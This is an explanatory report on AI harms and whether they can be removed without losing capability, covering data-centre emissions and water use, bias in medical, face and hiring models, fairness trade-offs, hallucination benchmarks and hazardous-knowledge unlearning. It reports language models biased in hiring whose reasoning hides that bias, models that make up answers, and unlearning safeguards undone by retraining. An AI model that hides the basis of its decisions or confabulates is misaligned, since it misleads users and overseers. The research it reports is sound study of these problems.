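Data centres of every kind used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025. In its 2026 report on AI and energy, the IEA projected that they would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Electricity use in data centres built for AI grew by 50%.

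If electricity use goes from 485 to 950 TWh, carbon per kilowatt-hour has to fall by 49% just to keep emissions level. The IEA expects emissions to double, reaching around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* (2025) projected that emissions would peak at about 320 million tonnes by 2030 and fall to 300 million by 2035. In that projection, renewables would meet nearly half of the extra demand to 2030, but coal and gas would meet over 40%.

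All this growth has come while AI was becoming much more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, enough to run a television for about nine seconds, but cautions that nobody independent has verified its estimates. The figure also excludes heavier tasks such as making a video or running an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps), which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

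If electricity per task fell tenfold while total electricity use rose 50%, AI data centres did about 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024. The main providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work. This estimate is rough because the data centres also train models, but it suggests that heavier use contributed at least as much to the growth as new users did.

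Economists call it a rebound when efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. Some of the growth in AI use must be rebound, since few people would leave an agent working all night if each step still cost what it did in 2023. Some would have happened anyway, because models became good enough to be worth using. Emissions per task fell while total emissions rose. The fall per task is abatement in the strict sense, but warming depends on the total.

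AI's electricity use is also tied to capability in a way that its carbon emissions are not. Developers have usually made models more capable by training them with more computing, and newer "reasoning" models also compute for longer before they answer. A service that only has to match last year's best answers needs much less electricity each year. But if the service has to offer the best model anyone can build, developers use the efficiency gains for the next improvement, so a cap on electricity would eventually limit capability.

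### Clean on paper and clean on the grid

Companies report their emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based figure uses the actual mix of power sources on the local grid. The market-based figure counts clean power the company has bought under contract, even if it was generated elsewhere or at a different time of day.

Counting emissions by contract rather than by location can give a much lower total. For 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 15.1 million tonnes from purchased electricity by location and 2.8 million by contract, which is 81% less. By the contract-based figure, Alphabet has already made nearly the whole cut in the worked example. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) puts Meta's total footprint at 21.7 million tonnes by location and 11.9 million after counting its contracts.

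Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2%. Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, takes this as proof in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that a company can grow quickly without a matching growth in carbon. The claim has some merit, because Google signed contracts in 2025 for over 12 gigawatts of new clean energy rather than only buying credits from old dams. But the 2% fall is a market-based figure, and the carbon-free share of the electricity in Google's data centres slipped from 66% to 65% over the same year (S&P Global, 2026). Google's carbon-free supply roughly kept pace with its rapid growth, which is an achievement, but its electricity did not get cleaner.

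A company's reported emissions can depend heavily on its electricity contracts. Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% in 2025, while its electricity use rose by only 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Its reported carbon per kilowatt-hour therefore rose more than eightfold, although there was no comparable change at the power stations. Much of the increase came from Microsoft's decision to rely less on certificates from existing renewable projects, which don't necessarily cause anyone to build new ones. The company says it is moving towards investments that finance new clean supply. If it does, a better policy will have made its reported emissions look worse. Outsiders can't distinguish this kind of increase from a rise in actual emissions unless companies publish figures both with and without the effect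 of their contracts, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### Why companies are missing their goals

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run many of America's largest data centres. All four set climate goals before the AI boom, but each company's emissions rose in 2025. The increases below come from Harder.

| Company | Rise in emissions in 2025 | Climate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16% | Net zero by 2040 |
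| Google | 18% | Net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | 25% | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 |
| Meta | 45% | Net zero by 2030, now under review |

Google's emissions were 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. In November 2026 Meta became the first of the four to announce it was reconsidering its timetable. Two of its executives wrote that they had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs, but "the reality has been far more complex." Clancy reports that they blamed the pace of AI expansion, long queues for permits and grid connections, and a shortage of low-carbon building materials.

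The identity at the start of this section covers only the running of data centres, but making their chips, steel and concrete also produces emissions. Meta's emissions from capital goods rose by 58% in 2025, and Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, partly because its Asian suppliers depend on grids with little clean power. In principle, these emissions can also be cut without cutting AI use, since a chip works just as well if its factory ran on solar power. But Google and Meta don't run those factories, and low-carbon steel and concrete are further from being ready substitutes than wind and solar power.

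Clean electricity can already replace fossil power, but new supply is slow to arrive. Less than half of the clean capacity that Meta has under contract is generating power. According to the IEA, technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and their conditional deals with planned small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. Many data-centre developers are planning gas plants on their own sites rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that this will save much time, because turbines are scarce and supplying a data centre's uneven load reliably means building 30% to 70% more capacity than the load requires. Only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

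Building gas plants for data centres can also lock in emissions. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units totalling more than 5,200 megawatts to serve Meta's data centres. If they ran two-thirds of the time and emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would produce about 12 million tonnes a year, as much as Meta's net footprint in 2025. Plants like these usually run for decades, and closing one early means writing off the money spent on it.

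A company doesn't have a reason to remove a harm just because it can do so while keeping the service. If it waits two years for clean power, it loses two years of revenue and perhaps falls behind its competitors. If it burns gas in the meantime, most of the damage falls on other people, and where there is no carbon tax the company pays nothing for it. Waiting would also affect users. If governments had insisted in 2025 that every new data centre run on newly built clean power, there would have been less AI for a few years. Over a decade, users could lose almost nothing, so emissions are much easier to separate from AI use in the long run than in the short run.

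Governments could speed this up, but so far they have mostly relied on voluntary measures. At COP31, the United Nations climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish hosts launched a pledge on AI with the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise to power AI infrastructure sustainably, "for example by" increasing the share that runs on low-emission energy. They also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations". Governments can tick boxes in an annex, including one for progressively requiring AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. ITU (2026) promises annual tracking until 2030.

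The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, but only nine were from countries, including South Korea, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The United States had stayed away from the talks. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own new target, a 65% cut in the carbon intensity of its electricity by 2030, compared with 2019. Such a target reduces emissions per unit of electricity, which can be done without cutting use, but it doesn't limit total emissions. If a company's electricity use triples while its carbon intensity falls by 65%, its emissions rise by 5%.

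### Water and local air pollution

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and gas and coal plants also use water for cooling. Data centres can use other cooling methods, though some take more electricity. Axios reports that Microsoft improved a key measure of water efficiency by 25% from its 2022 level, but its total water consumption still rose, for the same reason that total electricity use did.

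Where the water comes from matters more than how much a company uses worldwide. Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% in 2025 but rose by 24% in regions under high water stress, according to Harder. Microsoft says it returned more water to watersheds worldwide than it withdrew last year, but water returned elsewhere does little for a town whose own river is low. The estimated water used to generate Meta's electricity rose by 37% before counting its clean-energy purchases, so switching to wind or solar power would save water as well as cut carbon emissions.

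Gas turbines pollute the local air with nitrogen oxides, and coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide and soot. Engineers have known for decades how to remove most of these pollutants from the exhaust. As with water, a contract for clean power in another state does not reduce the harm to people living next to the turbines. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates the monetary value of the damage from data centres' local air pollution, projects their carbon emissions, and separates the damage caused by where companies build from the damage caused by their growing demand for power. Better siting and filters can reduce the local damage without changing the AI models, but as with carbon, someone has to give companies a reason to adopt them.

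## Which biases and errors can be removed without loss of accuracy?

Whether removing a bias makes a model's answers worse depends mostly on where the bias came from. Scaling alone will not remove bias, and removing it changes the answers users get. Carbon emissions can be removed without changing the model, because they come from the power supply.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their diagnoses,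 laboratory results and insurance claims.

The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sick people cost more, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients got less care, so they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and predicting costs more accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' illness more.

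Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new versions that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows the share of all costs and chronic conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the software predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
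| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from the first version to the third makes the service 27% worse at finding expensive patients but 41% better at finding sick ones. The manufacturer's choice wasn't foolish, since the hospitals did hope to save money. But the programmes work by managing illness, and if the service is meant to find sick patients, removing the bias doesn't reduce its accuracy.

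The best-known figure from this research, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above that threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. None of the retrained versions came close to 46.5%, so the figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what a fix would achieve.

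The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors, who had the final say on most patients, had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

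### Too few examples

Face-analysis software had a different fault. Developers built and tested it largely on light-skinned faces, which made up 79.6% of one standard test set and 86.2% of another. Such a test can hide a serious failure. If dark-skinned women are 4% of the faces, errors on 35% of them add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru put together a more balanced set of photographs, of members of parliament, for an audit called Gender Shades. In 2017 they used it to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The highest error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. They sent the companies the results that December and published them two months later, naming the companies.

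*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the groups each program classified best and worst.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
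| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Error rates for light-skinned men were already close to zero and fell by up to 0.3 points. Overall error rates fell because most of the mistakes had been on dark-skinned women, so reducing the bias was largely the same task as improving the product.

The companies did not reduce these errors until a public audit exposed them. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still misclassified the gender of 31.4% and 22.5% of dark-skinned women, but of no light-skinned men. Nobody had tested their earlier versions, so they may have been improving too, but their error rates for dark-skinned women were well above those of Microsoft and Face++.

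Success on one task did not mean success on others. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for White ones. Collecting more data can also cause harm. IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help with face recognition.

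In June 2020, during protests over racial equity, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. Many critics objected to police surveillance itself, and a program that recognises everyone equally well is also better at tracking them. Unlike the bias, the harm from surveillance is therefore tied to the service.

### Hiring decisions by language models

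Language models pick up associations with race and sex from their training text, and no one has a neutral copy of human writing to train them on instead. The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this instruction on models that screen job applicants. They gave the models applications that differed only in a signal of race or sex, such as a name, and compared how often each group got an interview. The qualifications were the same, so a model could not gain accuracy by treating the applicants differently.

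Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In simple tests like those in earlier research, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates below two percentage points for the four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta.

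Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the experimenters removed the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the experimenters told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's race or sex changed. It never mentioned either in its reasoning, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading its explanations.

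Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' internal workings. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers define. To find it, the experimenters averaged the activations over texts about men and over texts about women, took the difference, and rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They then measured how far along u each average lay and called the midpoint b. Whenever the model read anything, they replaced its activations v with

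v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u is the position of the activations along u. Suppose texts about men average 3 and texts about women average −1, so b is 1. A résumé at 2.6 moves down to 1, and one at −0.8 moves up to 1. The model can no longer use this direction to tell the two applicants apart, but whatever it represents at right angles to u stays the same. The experimenters made the same edit for race, in every layer of the model.

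The edit reduced the gaps to less than one point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, even though the experimenters had found the directions using simple, artificial examples rather than real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni club, which deleting names would not have removed.

Karvonen and Marks ran MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before and after the edit to see what else the models lost. The last column counts only the part of the score above the 25% a model could get by guessing.

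| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Share of the score above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 7.7% |

Removing the bias barely reduces Mistral's accuracy, but it noticeably reduces the smallest model's. The method also matters. In early trials, setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

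A hiring tool doesn't need a high MMLU score, and a recruiter has no legitimate use for an applicant's race, so even the worst loss in the table might be acceptable there. Leaving the edit on in a general assistant would be a bad idea, since a doctor who asks about a drug needs an answer that accounts for the patient's sex.

The evidence is still thin. It covers four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, two races and two sexes, and hiring prompts that mostly lacked a detailed job description. Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt, on two smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt wording changed. An employer that rents a closed model can't edit its activations and has to rely on the developer to do it.

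### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a program with the right target and plenty of data can look biased if the event it predicts is more common in one group than in another. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

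Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a short piece of algebra. Take 1,000 people, a share p of whom will reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of these reoffenders whom the program wrongly rates low risk, so it correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of wrong flags divided by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend. This gives

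FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the program flags | 350 | 210 |
| Others whom it flags | 150 | 90 |
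| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A court could require equal false positive rates, but either way of achieving them would make the program less accurate. Lowering the first group's rate to 13% at the same PPV would mean missing 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Raising the second group's rate to 30% would require wrongly flagging another 120 people in that group. After that change, people rated high-risk would have a 70% chance of reoffending in the first group and 50% in the second, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

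In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 COMPAS defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. Even if everything else had been equal, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which pushed the ratio closer to two.

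These differences can lengthen people's prison sentences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to the sentence. If it added a year, people in the example's first group who would not reoffend would serve an average of two months more than such people in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

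- Among people with a score of 60%, about 60% of each group should turn out to reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly. They can approximately hold only if one of those conditions approximately holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning the probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so a court would still face the problem if it stopped using the software.

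Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.95 and the FNR fell to 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5% and 2%, a gap of 3 points instead of 17. A more capable system would help if it could predict that well, but a defendant's file may not contain enough information to predict the next two years so accurately.

Base rates may also be wrong. COMPAS's critics and defenders both had to rely on official records, which show only what the police and courts noticed. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a program can satisfy these fairness measures and still preserve a bias in the outcomes themselves, for example if the police are quicker to decide that minorities have violated parole. To the extent that such bias explains the gap in base rates, COMPAS has the same fault as the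 hospital software, and a better target would reduce the conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition should be relaxed where a gap remains. One reply is that nobody needs to meet all the conditions, and that we can choose the measure that suits the use. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, because the score was meant to direct help to the sick. Where a high score brings punishment, there is a good case for equalising false positive rates, since the people wrongly flagged are the ones harmed.

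The reply is sensible, but some people will still have a reasonable complaint whichever measure we choose. The conflict is also hard to classify as either separable from capability or tied to it, because removing one unfairness creates another, and making the system less capable would not help.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A system can make fewer errors by not answering when its confidence is low. IBM ran its own version of the face test, counting only answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%.

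Language models often do the opposite and make up a fact when they don't know it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure the habit, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that a model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

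The rates for leading models in late 2026 range from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, after two Gemini models. On the earlier version, *AA-Omniscience*, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Since strong models can have high or low rates and very weak ones can have low rates, the habit probably depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

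However, a low hallucination rate does not make a model useful. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, because it gives wrong answers to 12 of every 21 questions it fails to get right. A model that answered 40% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 20% would also get 12% wrong, but it would give users about half as many right answers.

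OpenAI has shown that a developer can reduce guessing and improve accuracy at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how reducing guessing alone would have affected accuracy. Some other models had become less accurate as they guessed less.

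A model that declines to guess will probably give fewer correct answers, because a few guesses are right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and its best guess on each has a 30% chance of being correct. If it guesses, the user gets about 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and if it declines, the user gets neither. A patient asking about a dose is much better off with the refusals, but a programmer who can run each suggestion and discard the failures would prefer the guesses. Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts which might not work are useful in coding. If the model could distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones, it could decline only the bad ones and lose fewer correct answers.

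Developers also respond to how others score their models. A test that gives a point for each right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one rewards a model for always guessing. The net score in the benchmark that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025 takes off a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the benchmark was introduced, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

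## Can hazardous knowledge be removed from a capable model?

Many people would prefer AI models to know less about a few subjects, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Across models, hazardous knowledge has risen almost in step with general capability, but this correlation does not show whether a developer could remove that knowledge from one model and keep its other capabilities. The two main approaches are unlearning, which suppresses the dangerous knowledge after a model has been trained on everything, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

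### What to forget and what to keep

Researchers begin by choosing a forget set, which contains text the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text it should keep. They want the model to become much worse on the forget set and hardly any worse on the retain set, which represents the service.

Measuring the loss is difficult because a test made up of real weapon instructions would itself be dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which Ren and colleagues used to compare models' hazardous knowledge, instead tests closely related knowledge that is harmless on its own. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. One biology question asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells, information that someone developing a gene therapy might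 need.

A high score on the biology questions does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, and it may not even show much knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore used two cleaned-up versions of the test. For one, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. For the other, they had the model rate each answer to 1,076 questions without seeing the alternatives.

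*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out that low WMDP accuracy is not enough to show selective forgetting. A model that could no longer read the questions would also score 25%. Researchers usually run MMLU, a broad knowledge test, alongside WMDP, but only a handful of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the hazard. If a model's virology score fell from 80% to 25% and nothing else changed, its average across the subjects would fall by less than one point.

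The choice of retain set can hide the same loss. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) both use general Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training does not specifically protect the virology that a vaccine developer uses.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later researchers often use as a comparison. RMU trains the finished model a little further, pushing its activations towards a random direction when it processes text from the forget set and keeping them close to their original values when it processes text from the retain set.

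On benchmarks, a model's hazardous knowledge can appear to be suppressed with little loss of general knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. The method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small model, from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. Counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing, the method suppressed 92% of the hazardous knowledge that the test could detect and 2.5% of the general knowledge.

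However, the knowledge is still in the model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, observe that these methods typically mask an ability and leave most of the machinery behind it untouched. In an example from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, brief retraining raised a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 26% back to 51%. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods also fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which people often do to run it on cheaper hardware. O'Brien and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid the suppression methods they tested. A company could therefore remove the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

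These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers controls who retrains it and can screen questions and answers.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start would last longer than removing it later. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different data, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

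The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had compiled from the 24,453 scientific documents in WMDP's biology forget set. In the second, a small classifier checked whether each flagged document was about the hazard or just used some of the same words. More than 91% of documents never reached the classifier, and running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used for training.

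The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list caught. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

When the filtered models rated answers one at a time, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring slightly higher than unfiltered models with the best suppression methods. The team found that filtering did not lower scores on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and virology or on tests of common sense and reading. The filtered models also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models withstood.

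The models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the public biology questions, only four points more than always picking the longest answer would score. The cleaned-up questions make the comparison fairer, but the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would work as well on a model with far more knowledge of the surrounding science.

### Filtering single words

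Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of data filtering changes with scale by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens. An article about indoor farming may mention food poisoning in a single sentence. A document-level filter has to keep that sentence or discard the whole article, while a token-level filter can remove only the medical words. They tried leaving the filtered tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, but replacing them with a blank marker worked better.

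To compare the filters, they asked how much computing an ordinary model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an ordinary model needs to do equally well

For the largest models, filtering out documents slowed the learning of medical text about 30-fold, and replacing single tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. The fully trained token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because ordinary models improved at predicting medical text faster with size than filtered models, which had only the remaining text to learn from.

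The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change. When the token-filtered model answered health questions in its own words, its answers were at least ten times less likely to be correct. In one answer, it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

A model that produces nonsense about medicine is unsafe for patients, so Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse health questions. The model trained on data with the medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. Refusal was easy to learn because the model only had to recognise unfamiliar material. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could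 not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious diseases while answering those about neurology.

Even the best classifier in the study disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

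### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the effect of such filtering mistakes. They point out that when the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They instead train the model on everything, but steer the unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can later delete.

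In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove what it learned about biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model in the usual way. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

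The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model learns as usual from every token that slips through. The leakage also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

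In models trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same level of other knowledge. It slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%, and recovering the biology took seven times as much retraining as it did after RMU. A strict filter resisted retraining equally well, but it also removed every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The models were tiny, and the team measured only how well they predicted text, so this is a proof of concept.

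An advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this by giving a model with 800 million parameters separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which a developer can switch on in any combination. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. Deletion reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models already made up of many specialised "experts", moving the hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

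### Viruses in protein models

Protein language models learn by filling in hidden parts of the amino-acid sequences of millions of proteins, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually release these and similar biological models with open weights. Their main safeguard has been to leave viruses out of the training data, as they did for ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a model of whole genomes.

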